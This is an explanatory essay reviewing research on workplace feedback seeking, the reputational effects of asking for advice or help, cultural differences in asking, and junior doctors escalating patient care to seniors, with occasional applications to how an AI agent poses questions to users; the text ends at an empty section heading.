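Asking did better than watching (.13 against −.03), though the figure for watching comes from only two studies. Anseel and colleagues also point out that the usual reasoning overlooks what has to happen before feedback seeking can improve performance: the supervisor has to give a useful reply, and the employee has to understand, accept and use it. Almost nobody had studied how supervisors replied. People who are doing badly may also seek more feedback, which would hide some of the benefit.

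*Does seek feedback improve performance?* (Zhang, Qin and Liu, 2020), a later meta-analysis of 62 samples with 15,141 people, found a correlation of .33 between feedback seeking and performance. This seems to overturn the earlier result, but much of the gap may come from how researchers measured the two. The correlation was .43 when the same people reported both on a single occasion, and .15 when researchers collected the data over time and from more than one source. The meta-analysis also counted innovation as performance, and innovation was more strongly correlated with feedback seeking (.41) than ordinary task performance was (.26). Most of the samples came from East Asia, where the link was also stronger.

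The more careful studies therefore suggest a small benefit. In both analyses, asking is more closely related to task performance than watching is. Zhang and colleagues found an association with task performance of .28 for asking (inquiry) and .05 for watching (monitoring). We would expect this pattern if watching mostly yields ambiguous cues. For agents, too, reading a file is not interchangeable with asking a person. But monitoring in these studies meant reading other people's reactions, which are much more ambiguous than a file that states the year's start date.

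### Criticism, ambition and confidence

Criticism doesn't seem to discourage people from seeking feedback. Those who had received more negative feedback also sought more feedback (a correlation of .26), and the correlation for positive feedback was similar (.23). (Anseel and colleagues give .46 for negative feedback in their text, but in their tables that figure is for inquiry in a single study.) Perhaps people who hear that their work is poor have more to gain from finding out why.

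The Fox School of Business's *Seek and Ye Shall Find* describes a study by Subodha Kumar and colleagues that supports the same conclusion without relying on people's memories of how often they asked. The study used about 11,000 feedback exchanges at four organizations. Employees who requested feedback tended to get lower scores but more detailed comments, and were more likely to ask again even after a low score. People who had already chosen to ask may be less sensitive to criticism than those who never did.

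Employees who wanted above all to look competent sought somewhat more feedback than others (.20), though one might expect them to avoid asking. They may value feedback as a way to improve their results or impress the boss. The measure also combines people who want to prove themselves with people who want to avoid failing, and the second group may well ask less.

Confidence can make people seek feedback more or less. Anseel and colleagues found that people with more confidence in their ability to do the job sought more feedback (.21), presumably because they had less to fear from it. Morrison and Sherf (2019), in *Encouraging More Feedback Seeking at Work*, describe high confidence as a barrier, unless the person also tends to consider other people's points of view. A confident employee may see little need for feedback. In the model, confidence reduces both the drawbacks of asking and the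 value of the answer, so either result fits. This is a weakness of the model, which explains these results more easily than it could have predicted them.

### From feedback to other questions

Anseel and colleagues deliberately left out studies of people seeking advice, help, or information unrelated to their performance. Asking "How am I doing?" is probably more uncomfortable than asking "Which team did you mean?", so their figures may overstate how much face and ego hold people back from ordinary questions about a task.

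Sherf, Croitoru and McElroy (2024), in *A reinforcement sensitivity theory view of seeking behaviors at work*, combined feedback, information, advice and help seeking in one meta-analysis. In their call for data, *Request for published and unpublished studies on seeking behaviors at work* (2022), they also requested studies of people who invite others to voice their opinions. Reinforcement sensitivity theory, from personality research, holds that people respond to possible rewards and possible threats through partly separate systems. The cost-value model combines both into one sum, so reducing the threat has the same effect as an equal increase in reward. If the systems are separate, a person who is very sensitive to threat may stay silent however useful the answer would be. Telling that person how valuable questions are would then do little, and making the question feel safer would help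 more.

### What makes asking easier

The people being asked can make asking much easier or harder. Employees sought more feedback from transformational leaders (.33), meaning leaders who attend to each person's needs and encourage people to question how things are done. A good relationship with the supervisor had one of the strongest links to inquiry in the analysis (.43), but about zero link to monitoring in the only study that measured it. A good relationship seems to matter when people have to speak up, and hardly at all when they only watch. Asking may also build the relationship.

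The effort of asking matters, as well as the fear of losing face. In a study of 170 pairs of employees and supervisors (Whitaker, 2007), employees who felt that the people around them supported feedback sought more of it, were clearer about their roles and got higher performance ratings. With coworkers, the strength of the link between support and asking depended on how much effort it took to ask.

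A manager can also change who sees the questions. In Ashford and Northcraft's experiment, students asked more when they knew that everyone asked, and also when they could ask in private. Neither effect replaced the other. If a manager tells the analyst that all new people ask questions, but takes those questions only in the team's shared channel, the analyst still has to ask in front of the team.

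## Does asking for help make a person look less competent?

Sometimes it does, depending on what the person asks for, whom they ask and what position they hold. The popular claim that asking makes people look smart comes largely from one 2015 paper about advice, which is only one of the things a new employee might ask for. The analyst at the retailer could ask the manager for any of these:

- A fact: "When does our financial year start?"
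- Advice: "How would you present these figures to the board?"
- Help: "I can't get the sales data to match. Could you look at it with me?"
- Feedback: "What was wrong with my last report?"

INFORMS's *It's OK for male execs to ask directions and business advice* (2015) points out that someone who asks for advice still makes the decision. Asking for advice also implies that the asker and the adviser have similar values. Someone who asks for help is usually admitting that they are stuck. The manager could easily think better of the analyst for one of these questions and worse for another.

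### The advice experiments

Earlier research focused more on people's fear of asking for help than on whether that fear was justified. In *Seeking Advice in the Workplace*, Rowsey (2022) cites Lee's *The Social Costs of Seeking Help* (2002) as part of the evidence that people hold back mainly because they expect to look less competent.

In *Smart People Ask for (My) Advice*, Brooks, Gino and Schweitzer (2015) tested both the fear of looking less competent and how others judge someone who asks. They ran five experiments with about 1,500 participants, according to Government Executive (2015), and describe several of them in Scientific American's *Asking Advice Makes a Good Impression*.

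In the experiment on fear, 199 students had to answer seven questions from an IQ test. Half would earn a dollar for each correct answer, and the other half would earn a dollar for each point, out of seven, that a partner gave them for competence. Before starting, each student could ask the partner for advice, send a neutral greeting or send nothing. Of the students paid for correct answers, 73.5% asked for advice, compared with 32.7% of those paid for their competence rating. Fear may not explain the whole gap, because advice was also worth less to students who earned nothing directly for correct answers.

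In another experiment, 170 students each finished a brain teaser under time pressure and then received a message from a partner who was supposedly about to attempt the same task. The partner was actually a computer. Every message said "I hope it went well", and some also asked for advice. Students who were asked for advice rated the partner as more competent than the others did, and said they would be more likely to ask that partner for advice in future.

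Brooks and colleagues attribute this benefit to flattery. Being asked for advice makes people feel more confident in themselves, and they conclude that anyone who came to them must have good judgment. The benefit was larger when the asker went to the rater than when they went to someone else, which is why the title includes "(My)".

The effect also depended on the adviser's expertise. In a follow-up, an experimenter asked participants for advice on a subject they had said they knew little about, such as sports or geography. The participants thought less of the experimenter for asking. Asking about a very easy task neither raised nor lowered the asker's rating. Brooks told Entrepreneur that asking works best when the task is difficult and the adviser feels like an expert, at least compared with the asker.

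The adviser in the brain-teaser experiment had never seen the partner do anything, so a single sentence could greatly change the adviser's impression. The partner also asked before attempting the task. When an analyst asks for advice after two failed attempts, the manager has more evidence to judge by, and some of it reflects badly on the analyst.

### How far to trust the result

Francesca Gino's other work has come under serious suspicion. In 2023 Data Colada, a blog by three behavioural scientists, presented evidence of data tampering in four papers Gino co-authored, all now retracted. Gino sued the three bloggers and Harvard. The advice paper isn't one of the four. The bloggers also wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, none of Gino's co-authors carried out or helped with data collection for the studies in question, so who collected the data matters a good deal in judging Gino's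 other papers.

Some of the co-authors set up Many Co-Authors to find out. They listed 138 of Gino's papers and invited all 143 co-authors to say, for each study, where the data came from and who still had them. The project publishes the answers without vetting them, so they show who says they handled a paper's data, but not whether the data are reliable. The list includes two related papers that Brooks and Gino both co-wrote, one about whether asking questions makes people more likeable and one about the costs of ignoring advice, so neither would count as independent support.

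A replication by a separate team would be stronger evidence than any of this. As of 2022, Rowsey knew of no other paper that had tested how competent advice seekers seem. Rowsey's own experiments differ from the original in an important way, because the raters are onlookers whom nobody has asked for anything, so flattery can't affect their ratings.

### What onlookers think

Only some of Rowsey's experiments compare people who asked with people who didn't. In the clearest of these, 605 participants joined small online groups and became either team leaders or ordinary members, supposedly by vote but really at random. Each then watched someone of the other rank solve a maths problem, with or without advice. Ordinary members scored 4.50 out of seven for competence when they took advice and 4.78 when they worked alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Leaders scored 5.18 with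 advice and 5.96 without, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

Asking didn't raise anyone's standing here. This doesn't refute Brooks and colleagues, who wouldn't predict a benefit for an easy algebra problem, but it suggests that only the person asked may think better of the asker. The evidence that leaders lose more than members is also weaker than it looks, because the printed figures show a difference between the two drops that could be due to chance. Rowsey describes a further experiment as a replication, but its printed averages show leaders gaining from advice while the text says they lost, so I would give it little weight.

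How a person uses advice may affect how competent they look more than asking for it does. Rowsey had participants watch a recording of someone estimating the number of trees in New York City. Someone who turned down advice scored 5.60 for competence. Someone who heard the advice but ignored it scored 5.34, which isn't reliably different, and someone who moved halfway towards it scored 4.86. People seemed less competent the more they relied on the advice, even though it was closer to the true number. The participants didn't know the true number and apparently took a change of mind as a sign of weakness.

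### Leaders, and especially men

The most direct evidence of a penalty for seeking help comes from *Are male leaders penalized for seeking help?* (Rosette, Mueller and Lebel, 2015). In its first study, business students took turns as leader for a day on expeditions such as climbing Kilimanjaro, and 65 of the 144 students completed a questionnaire. Some reported how much each leader had asked for help and others rated the leader's competence, so the result couldn't come from one person's general impression of a leader. Men who asked for more help were rated less competent, but there was no such link for women. A struggling leader may both need more help and look less competent, so the expeditions can't show that asking for help lowered the men's ratings.

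In two experiments that dealt with that problem, students read about a senior manager, Mr or Ms Chris Bennett, who called a meeting about a major client's problem and either asked the people there for help or didn't. Asking lowered Mr Bennett's competence rating from 4.98 to 4.26 in the experiment with 255 students, and from 4.94 to 3.92 in the one with 103. Ms Bennett's rating fell by 0.21 and 0.09, which could be chance. Students seemed to mark Mr Bennett down because asking made him less like their idea of a typical leader, and they did not see him as weaker.

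These results don't transfer directly to a newcomer. Bennett was at the top of the firm and asked subordinates, who may expect a leader to have answers, whereas the analyst is new and asks more senior people. Rowsey found no reliable difference between the ratings of a man and a woman, each three months into a job, who sent a colleague the same request (4.21 and 4.31). Everyone in that experiment asked, so it can't show whether asking lowered both ratings, but it gives no evidence that a male newcomer is judged more harshly for asking than a female one.

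### Easy questions and questions someone has already answered

Rowsey's work is more useful on how to ask. In an experiment with 787 participants, a new employee called Mark emailed a colleague he had never met for advice on combining two sets of customer data. Participants rated him more competent when he had already spent a fair amount of time on the problem (4.39, against 4.05 when he hadn't), and when his manager had called the task difficult (4.33, against 4.11 for an easy one). His training record mattered most, with a rating of 4.47 if he had done well and 3.97 if he had barely passed.

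Rowsey asked a separate group of 125 people how long someone should work on a task before asking for help. The most common answer was about half an hour for an easy task and an hour and a quarter for a hard one. These are strangers' opinions about one kind of task, and they concern what looks right, which may not be what saves the firm money.

The best evidence here on factual questions comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions and vote on them. Rowsey analysed 87,751 questions and counted one as a success if it received a solution and more than zero votes. Questions that included the asker's own code did better, which fits the finding about effort. Longer questions did worse, as did those where the top reply linked to another page on the site, which suggests that somebody had already answered the same question. Votes also change a user's public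 reputation score, so asking something that anyone could have looked up can lower it.

Stack Overflow has a particular reason to dislike duplicate questions, because they clutter a public archive. A manager might be more forgiving the first time. The data also don't cover one person asking the same question twice, which may well look worse because it suggests that the person didn't listen.

### Asking for criticism

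Asking for feedback seems more promising, at least when the asker wants to hear about faults. Scientific American describes an experiment by Liljenquist and Galinsky in which business students acted out a performance review. Some students playing junior managers received a surprisingly bad review and asked how they could improve. The students playing their bosses found them more likeable and more competent than those who didn't ask.

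Ashford and Tsui (1991) found a similar pattern among working managers. Superiors, peers and subordinates thought more highly of managers who sought negative feedback, and less highly of those who sought positive feedback. Good managers may be more willing to hear criticism, so asking for it may not be what raised their standing. But it is plausible that the kind of feedback matters, since "What should I fix?" suggests a wish to do better, while "Did you like it?" can sound like a request for praise.

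### Will the other person mind?

People who hesitate to ask may also expect a refusal, often wrongly. In *If you need help, just ask* (2008), Flynn and Lake had participants guess how many strangers they would have to approach before enough agreed to a favour, such as lending a phone or walking them to the campus gym. Participants then made the requests. Across three studies, participants underestimated people's willingness to help by as much as half. They seem to have considered how much trouble the favour was but overlooked how awkward it is to refuse someone face to face.

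Askers underestimate how many people will help when they ask directly, but participants overestimated how many would respond to a look that signalled a need for help. This is a drawback of the hints that newcomers use to save face. *Ask in Person* found that people making requests by email also overestimated how many strangers would agree. However, Newark, Flynn and Bohns argue that askers wrongly expect someone who refused once to refuse again.

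If people say yes partly because refusing is uncomfortable, some of them would rather not have been asked. Likewise, an AI agent shouldn't take a prompt answer as proof that its question was welcome. Zhao and Epley's more encouraging explanation, in *Surprisingly Happy to Have Helped*, is that askers underestimate how much other people want to help.

*Why Didn't You Just Ask?* (Bohns and Flynn, 2010) reports four studies in which people in a position to help underestimated how much embarrassment deters others from asking. They may therefore expect more requests than they get. A manager who tells the analyst "just ask if you need anything" may believe that this offer is enough.

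None of this work on willingness to help measures how competent the asker seems. A colleague can be glad to help and still think less of the person who asked. *Not Bowing Down Thine Ear*, by Qiu, Du and Lu, comes closer to measuring this. In five studies, people underestimated how well observers would think of them when they sought help from someone less competent overall. This needn't conflict with Brooks and colleagues' finding about non-expert advisers, who knew little about the subject they were asked about. A junior colleague may be less capable in general but know the report template perfectly well.

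### Which questions raise standing, and which lower it

| Question | Likely effect on the asker's standing | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on a hard task, from someone who knows the subject | Higher, in the adviser's eyes | Moderate at best: several experiments, but from one team, with doubts about one member's other work |
| Advice from someone who knows little about the subject | Lower | Weak: one follow-up by the same team |
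| Advice on an easy task, as seen by onlookers | Little change for ordinary team members | Weak: one experiment by Rowsey |
| Help, when a leader asks | Lower for men, little change for women | Moderate: a field study and two experiments by Rosette and colleagues, with mostly student raters |
| Criticism of one's own work | Higher | Moderate at best: a role-play and a survey of managers |
| A fact that is easy to look up | Lower | Weak for offices: the data come from a public website |

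Most of these ratings come from strangers who had known the asker for a few minutes. The analyst's manager will see months of work, and will probably judge the analyst much less on a question asked in the first week than on whether the reports are right.

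## Do people in different cultures ask differently?

People in different cultures do ask differently, but the differences are modest and don't follow the familiar pattern of Westerners speaking up and people from more hierarchical societies keeping quiet. Most research on feedback seeking comes from the United States, as Brutus and Cabrera point out in *The Influence of Personal Values on Feedback-Seeking Behaviors* (2004), so some of its findings about embarrassment may apply mainly to American offices. If the analyst worked for a retailer in Hong Kong or Mexico City, asking the manager a question might be more or less embarrassing.

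### Power distance

Power distance is how far people accept unequal authority. An analyst who accepts it readily expects the manager to make decisions alone, while one who accepts it less readily expects a say and feels free to question those decisions.

The measure comes from Geert Hofstede, who founded and managed IBM Europe's personnel research division. According to TD Magazine (2020), he studied 117,000 IBM employees in 40 countries between 1967 and 1973. He applied factor analysis, a statistical method that finds answers that rise and fall together, to each country's average answers. According to the Geert Hofstede exhibition, this analysis produced four dimensions of culture in the 1970s, including power distance, and used countries as a convenient proxy for societies.

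A score calculated this way describes a country and may be badly wrong about any one person in it. *Fashion Founded on a Flaw* (2013) criticizes researchers who use national scores to describe individuals or organizations, a mistake known as the ecological fallacy. It also objects to treating national culture as the sole cause of what people do.

The fallacy can even lead someone to predict the opposite of what individuals do. Suppose employees ask fewer questions, on average, in countries with high power distance. Within each of those countries, the people who most respect authority might still ask the most, because they care most about what the boss thinks. Anyone who used national scores to predict which colleagues ask the most would then pick the wrong ones.

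### What theory predicts

*The Impact of Culture on Feedback-Seeking Behavior* (Sully de Luque and Sommer, 2000) proposed how culture might affect the way people seek feedback. It distinguished inquiry from monitoring and included indirect inquiry, such as hinting or going through a third party. The table lists its main predictions about employees.

| Cultural difference | At one end | At the other end |
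|---|---|---|
| Whether people keep work and personal relationships apart | Apart: effort and misreading the answer are the main costs, and people ask directly | Together: losing face is the main cost, and people hint and monitor |
| Tolerance for ambiguity | Low: people seek more feedback when unsure, and costs deter them less | High: people seek less feedback when unsure, and costs deter them more |
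| Whether the individual or the group comes first | Individual: people ask directly | Group: people hint and monitor |
| Acceptance of differences in status | Low: people ask directly, and go to superiors and subordinates more than to peers | High: every cost seems greater, and people hint, monitor and turn to peers |

The last row covers power distance. Sully de Luque and Sommer argue that in a hierarchical firm, a superior may hear a question as an insult, because it implies that the superior or the organization has failed to do something. Employees also have to make more effort to reach someone far above them. And because feedback comes down mostly from a single source, they have less information to help them interpret it. All three costs in the cost-value model therefore rise with power distance.

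They expected people in group-minded cultures to avoid drawing attention to one person, and so to be more likely to ask "How are we doing?" than "How am I doing?" They did not expect them to want less feedback.

The predictions can also conflict. An analyst who dislikes uncertainty but greatly respects rank has strong reasons both to ask and to stay quiet. Sully de Luque and Sommer acknowledge this trade-off but can't say which reason is stronger. They drew their propositions from earlier research and left the testing to others.

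### Newcomers in the United States and Hong Kong

Morrison, Chen and Salgado (2004) compared how often new employees in the United States and Hong Kong sought feedback on their performance. Leung (2010) reports in *To seek or not to seek* that the more individualistic newcomers sought it more often. This fits the prediction and suggests that the Americans sought feedback more often than the Hong Kong newcomers.

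The role of power distance is harder to establish because Leung's summary contradicts itself. It describes the American newcomers as lower in power distance, but then links higher power distance with seeking feedback more often. The study is therefore safer to cite on individualism than on attitudes to authority.

*Conceptions of self and performance-related feedback in the U.S., Japan and China* (Bailey, Chen and Dou, 1997) also found that Americans showed more initiative in seeking feedback than Japanese or Chinese respondents did. But the Americans wanted to hear about their successes, while the Japanese and Chinese respondents were more interested in their failures. Some of the American evidence suggests that asking for criticism improves both a person's work and their standing. If so, the people who ask more often aren't necessarily asking the more useful questions.

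An older study of production workers in England and the United States (Earley and Stubblebine, 1989) goes against the prediction. Leung describes the English workers as higher in power distance and more comfortable with uncertainty. According to Sully de Luque and Sommer's propositions, both traits should lead them to ask less than the Americans, but they tended to seek more feedback.

### Six countries that don't fit

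Brutus and Cabrera surveyed 711 business students in six countries, who had worked for four and a half years on average. The students rated their agreement with statements such as "I often ask my supervisor about my performance" on a five-point scale. Higher numbers in the table mean that they saw more drawbacks to asking or used that way of seeking feedback more.

| Country | Perceived cost of asking | Direct inquiry | Indirect inquiry | Monitoring |
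|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 1.87 | 2.82 | 2.62 | 3.59 |
| China | 2.97 | 2.68 | 3.03 | 4.01 |
| United States | 2.35 | 2.56 | 2.68 | 3.73 |
| Spain | 1.96 | 2.43 | 2.63 | 3.71 |
| Netherlands | 2.07 | 2.32 | 2.60 | 3.58 |
| Canada | 2.41 | 2.24 | 2.61 | 3.70 |

Brockner (2001), whose research is about employees with little say in decisions, classes both Mexico and China as high power distance cultures and the United States as a low one. The theory predicts less direct inquiry in Mexico and China, but students there reported the most. Students in China perceived the highest cost in asking, and students in Mexico the lowest. The prediction about hinting and monitoring holds for China but not for Mexico.

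The Chinese students came first or second in every column. They may use every method of finding out how they are doing more often, or they may be more likely to agree with statements in a questionnaire. The samples also differed in ways unrelated to culture. Only 52 of the students were American, and the Dutch students were about ten years younger than most of the others and had roughly half the work experience. Brutus and Cabrera also could not check whether the questions meant the same thing in each language.

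Even taken at face value, the national differences are smaller than the differences between people in the same country. The largest gap in direct inquiry, between Mexico and Canada, is 0.58 points. In each of those countries, a typical student scored 0.7 to 0.9 points away from the national average. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen Canadian would ask more than a randomly chosen Mexican about three times in ten. For two countries closer together, such as China and the United States, the odds would be close to even.

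Students in all six countries also reported much more monitoring than direct inquiry. The difference was at least 0.77 points in every country, which is more than the largest difference between any two countries in direct inquiry. The comparison is rough because the two scales use different statements, but a preference for watching over asking doesn't seem to be unique to Americans.

### Differences within a country

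Brutus and Cabrera were more interested in personal values than in nationality. After controlling for country, they found that students who put a high value on tradition, which includes humility and respect for custom, saw slightly more downside to asking (a correlation of .11). Yet these students also asked directly (.13) and hinted (.14) a little more. Brutus and Cabrera had expected this, reasoning that people who care about fitting in with others have more use for others' opinions. In the cost-value model, these people see more downside to asking but also get more value from the answer.

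Each of these links accounts for less than 2% of the variation between students. The links hardly changed when Brutus and Cabrera stopped allowing for perceived cost, so perceived cost doesn't seem to explain why people with different values ask more or less.

Accepting a hierarchy may affect what people ask as well as how often. Leung studied 486 pairs of supervisors and subordinates at a logistics company's offices in China and Hong Kong. Employees who were more accepting of status differences saw less value in feedback as a way to improve their work, and more value as a way to make a good impression. Those who sought feedback to make an impression asked for more praise and less criticism, while those who wanted to improve asked for more criticism. In a very hierarchical firm, the analyst might go to the manager often but ask "Were you happy with the report?" when "What should I change?"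 would be more useful.

People may also hold back for different reasons in the same situation. MacDonald (2008), in *Motivational Differences in Feedback-Seeking Intentions*, compared how willing European-Canadian and Chinese participants were to seek feedback. Both groups were less willing in public than in private, which extends Ashford and Northcraft's finding about how an audience affects American students. This reluctance was related to the desire to protect one's image among the Chinese participants, but not among the European-Canadians. MacDonald also found some support for the prediction about whom people ask. The European-Canadians leaned more towards supervisors over peers than the Chinese participants did, and attitudes to power distance helped predict the Chinese participants' choice. The study measured intentions, however, and people may act differently in front of a real supervisor.

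More recent studies tend to measure power distance person by person, which avoids the ecological fallacy. Cubrich, Elicker and colleagues, in *Contextual feedback seeking*, started from the idea that a difference in rank discourages employees from approaching a supervisor, and that a strong personal belief in hierarchy could discourage them further. Qian, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Leaders’ Expressed Humility and Followers’ Feedback Seeking*, also treated power distance as varying between employees. In their sample of 248 employees and 57 supervisors, people with humbler leaders sought more feedback, apparently because they saw less risk to their image.

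A supervisor's example may help too. In *Leading by Example*, 273 employees in 32 organizations recorded their feedback exchanges with a supervisor for two weeks. Employees sought more feedback when their supervisors also sought it from them. This is only a correlation, and good relationships within a team might explain both. But the study was designed to examine workplaces with high power distance, so it gives some reason to think that managers there can make it easier for employees to ask questions by asking some themselves.

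### An agent with users in many countries

Users in different countries may react differently to an AI agent's questions. In a strongly hierarchical firm, the agent is in the position of a subordinate questioning a superior, and the user may take its questions as criticism. Sully de Luque and Sommer warn that human superiors take subordinates' questions this way.

Careful wording can avoid much of that risk. An agent that says "You didn't say which team" points out the manager's omission. It could get the same information without mentioning the omission by asking, "Should this go to the finance team or the regional sales team?" This wording is also quicker to answer, so an agent could use it with every user without knowing their culture.

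It is harder to say whether some users would want an agent to consult them more. In three of Brockner's studies, having little say in decisions reduced employees' commitment to their organization more in the United States and Germany than in China, Mexico and Hong Kong. This doesn't show that American and German users will want more questions from an agent, because the people studied were employees whose superiors had left them out, whereas an agent's user is in charge. Nor does it show whether a manager who believes in hierarchy would insist that subordinates check before they decide anything, or be annoyed that they can't manage without help.

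Users may also differ in how they answer. Sully de Luque and Sommer describe cultures in which much of a message's meaning depends on the setting and the speakers' relationship, though people everywhere communicate this way some of the time. Suppose the agent asks whether to send the quarterly report to the whole team, and the manager replies, "The figures are still very new." A colleague who knows the manager would probably understand this as a no. An agent that has only the words to go on could take the reply as background information and send the report. It would do better to state its interpretation, such as "I'll hold the report until you tell me to send it," so the manager can correct it.

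Brutus and Cabrera's figures suggest that setting an agent's habits by country or language would work badly, though both are easy to detect. Mexico and Spain share a language, but their students differed more on direct inquiry (2.82 and 2.43) than students in Mexico and China did (2.82 and 2.68). These figures are about people seeking feedback on their own work, so they don't show what anyone wants from an agent, but they are a reason not to guess a person's habits from the language they write in. A user's own replies, such as a manager answering the last three questions with "You decide," are better evidence than a national average.

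## What happens when junior doctors do not call a senior?

Patients can suffer harm that a more experienced doctor would have prevented. Researchers can rarely prove that calling a senior would have saved a particular patient. But hospitals record deaths, treatments and malpractice claims, so the effects of not asking are easier to trace in medicine than in an office.

Junior doctors are qualified but still training. North American hospitals call them residents, and the senior doctors who supervise them attending physicians. When a resident passes a problem to an attending, or a nurse passes one to a doctor, hospital staff call it escalation.

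### How trainees decide whether to call

Kennedy and colleagues (2009), in *Preserving Professional Credibility*, studied this decision on general medicine wards and in emergency departments at three urban teaching hospitals in Canada. They watched teams at work for 216 hours and interviewed people briefly afterwards. They then held 36 longer interviews using videotaped scenarios, to bring out influences that people don't usually put into words. The 124 participants included 57 residents, 28 medical students and 31 attending physicians. Three kinds of influence emerged:

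- The clinical question: how important it is, and whether a trainee is supposed to handle it alone.
- The supervisor: whether they are available and approachable.
- The trainee: how skilled they are, how much they want to be independent, and how they expect others to evaluate them.

In Kennedy and colleagues' study, trainees believed that asking too often, or about the wrong things, threatened their credibility. To protect it, they made a case for why a request mattered, waited for a good moment, worked out a plan before asking, and chose carefully which team member to ask. Working out a plan probably improves the call, because the senior has something to approve or correct. Waiting for a good moment is riskier, since the patient may get worse in the meantime. The study was designed to develop a framework, so it can't show how often trainees kept quiet or what happened to the patients.

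Hesitation about calling a senior is fairly common. The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors in the UK, surveys doctors in training every year and had about 50,000 replies in 2025. In its *National training survey 2025* (2025), 21% of trainees, and 29% of those in surgery, said they at least sometimes felt apprehensive or hesitant about escalating a patient to the supervising clinician. Only 4% of all trainees felt this way every day or week. In *The national training survey 2026* (2026), 79% again said they never hesitated.

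The newest doctors hesitate most. In *The future of education in an evolving landscape*, Gogo, Jenkins and Sleet break the 2025 answers down by grade: 38.6% of first-year doctors hesitate, compared with 6.2% of those in the eighth year of specialty training. Ashford and Northcraft argued that newcomers can ask with less embarrassment because everyone expects them to be uncertain. If so, that expectation doesn't seem to reassure new doctors much. New doctors may also hesitate more often because they have more problems to escalate.

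Some trainees have good reason to be wary of calling a senior. Patient Safety Learning's *Staff ‘belittled’ for contacting senior doctors, NHSE finds* describes reports that trainees at a Southampton teaching hospital were told not to ask for help out of hours "unless your patient is dying".

### Tracing silence to harm

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from malpractice claims. For *Medical Errors Involving Trainees* (Singh, Thomas and colleagues, 2007), specialist physicians reviewed closed claims from five American insurers. They found 889 cases in which an error had injured a patient, and trainees had played an important part in 240 of them. A third of the patients in those trainee cases died. Lack of supervision contributed to 54% of the trainee cases, compared with 7% of the others. Problems with handovers contributed to about a fifth of the trainee cases and about an eighth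 of the others.

Part of the gap in supervision is unsurprising, since fully trained doctors seldom need supervising. In 82% of the supervision failures, an attending physician failed to supervise a resident. That could mean that the attending never checked or that nobody called them, so the 54% figure doesn't show how many trainees kept quiet. The errors are also old, dating from 1979 to 2001. *An Examination of Medical Malpractice Claims Involving Physician Trainees* covers more recent claims, closed between 2012 and 2016. CRICO (2020), the insurer whose database supplied those claims, quotes the paper's conclusion that procedures were common in claims involving trainees and were often accompanied by inadequate supervision.

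*Supervision, scheduling, satisfaction and shared working* (Barton, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) compared trainees' ratings of out-of-hours supervision with deaths across 81 NHS trusts, the organizations that run England's public hospitals. Trusts with lower ratings tended to have more deaths than their patients' characteristics would predict (a correlation of −0.44). The ratings cover such things as whether trainees know who is supervising them and how often they have to work beyond their abilities, but not whether they called a senior. A shortage of senior staff could easily lead to both poor supervision and more deaths, and Barton and colleagues add that trainees may blame supervision after something has gone wrong.

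Delay also seems to be dangerous. *Emergency critical care*, a review, cites a study in which each extra hour before a critically ill patient reached intensive care was associated with 3% higher odds of death. That delay can happen because the unit is full, as well as because nobody called. Estimates of how often staff fail to escalate care for a deteriorating patient range from 10% to 50%, according to *Successfully initiating an escalation of care in acute ward settings*.

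Calling can look harmful in a simple comparison of patients, probably because staff call about the sickest ones. Gonem, Lemberger and colleagues (2024), in *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2*, studied respiratory patients in Nottingham. Of those for whom staff requested at least one urgent review outside office hours, 24.4% died in hospital, compared with 7.3% of the rest. *A retrospective records review comparing the care of patients*, based on 390 records, similarly found that patients who died had received better escalation than those who survived, but had been older and more seriously ill. Looking at what happens when somebody does call is therefore more informative.

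### Why "call me if you need me" fails

When a senior says "Call me if you need me", the junior has to recognise that something is wrong, and bears the embarrassment if the call turns out to be unnecessary.

Junior doctors can find it hard to recognise when a problem needs a senior. *Communication practices on 4 Harvard surgical services* (2009) examined how residents and attending surgeons communicated at four teaching hospitals, and MDedge's *Explicit Guidelines Improve Resident-Attending Communication* gives the main figures. Residents thought 61 of 80 critical events could go unreported without putting the patient at risk. They left 26 of the 80 unreported and told an attending about the other 54. The attending responded every time, and the conversation changed the patient's care in 18 cases.

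Residents must therefore have called about at least 35 events that they didn't think needed a call, so they were not relying only on their own sense of danger. The figures don't show whether the 18 useful conversations were about those events. If they were mostly about the 19 events that residents considered serious, the residents' judgment was better than it first appears. Caprice Greenberg, one of the researchers, said residents either felt unable to call or thought it unnecessary.

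These two problems need different remedies, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a call would prevent 50 points of harm if the patient is getting worse, and would cause the junior 2 points of embarrassment. Calling is then worthwhile whenever the chance that the patient is getting worse exceeds 4%. A junior who puts that chance at 1% when it is really 20% won't call. Neither will a junior who correctly puts it at 20% but expects 15 points of humiliation, because a 20% chance of preventing 50 points of harm is worth only 10 points. A friendlier senior would help the second junior but not the first, who misjudged the risk.

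*Supervised workplace learning in postgraduate training*, a synthesis of earlier research, found that trainees are more likely to seek support if supervisors make it clear when to call. A supervisor's irritation discourages them from calling, though perhaps only when the need to call isn't obvious, which is when a second opinion is most likely to be useful.

New doctors have yet to learn which cases need a call to a senior. *Learning Out of Hours* (Thomas, 2026) describes interviews with seven first-year doctors in the UK. They were unsure at first when to escalate, and felt better prepared after three to six months. The study was very small, but it suggests that "call me if you need me" works worst in the first months, when juniors most need help.

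### Lists of events that always require a call

A fixed list removes much of the judgment. Representatives of the four Harvard hospitals agreed on guidelines under which residents had to notify the attending surgeon of significant changes at any hour of any day. As MDedge describes them, the triggers included:

- the patient's admission, discharge, visit to an emergency department, or move into or out of intensive care
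- cardiac arrest, an unplanned breathing tube, a new abnormal heart rhythm or unstable circulation
- a significant neurological change or a major wound complication
- an unplanned blood transfusion, an invasive procedure, or a treatment error that needed correcting
- a trainee's own concern, or a request from a nurse or another doctor to call the attending

A resident can recognise most of these events without deciding how dangerous they are. Where a trigger requires judgment, such as a "significant" change, each specialty could define it for itself, because a urologist and a heart surgeon worry about different things. The last item covers any worry that the other items don't.

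*A Policy-based Intervention for the Reduction of Communication Breakdowns in Inpatient Surgical Care* (Arriaga, Elbardissi and colleagues, 2011) reports an audit of the hospitals before and after they adopted the policy. Residents also received a pocket card and periodic reminders. The share of critical events that no attending was told about fell from 33% (26 of 80) to 2% (1 of 47). Contact with an attending changed the patient's care in about a third of cases.

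This is a large improvement, but with only 47 events, the true rate afterwards could be as high as one in ten. The study had no comparison group, so another change at the same time may explain the improvement. It also measured communication, and more calls may not mean less harm to patients. Still, if a call changes care a third of the time, the other calls are probably worth the surgeon's time too.

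### Early-warning scores

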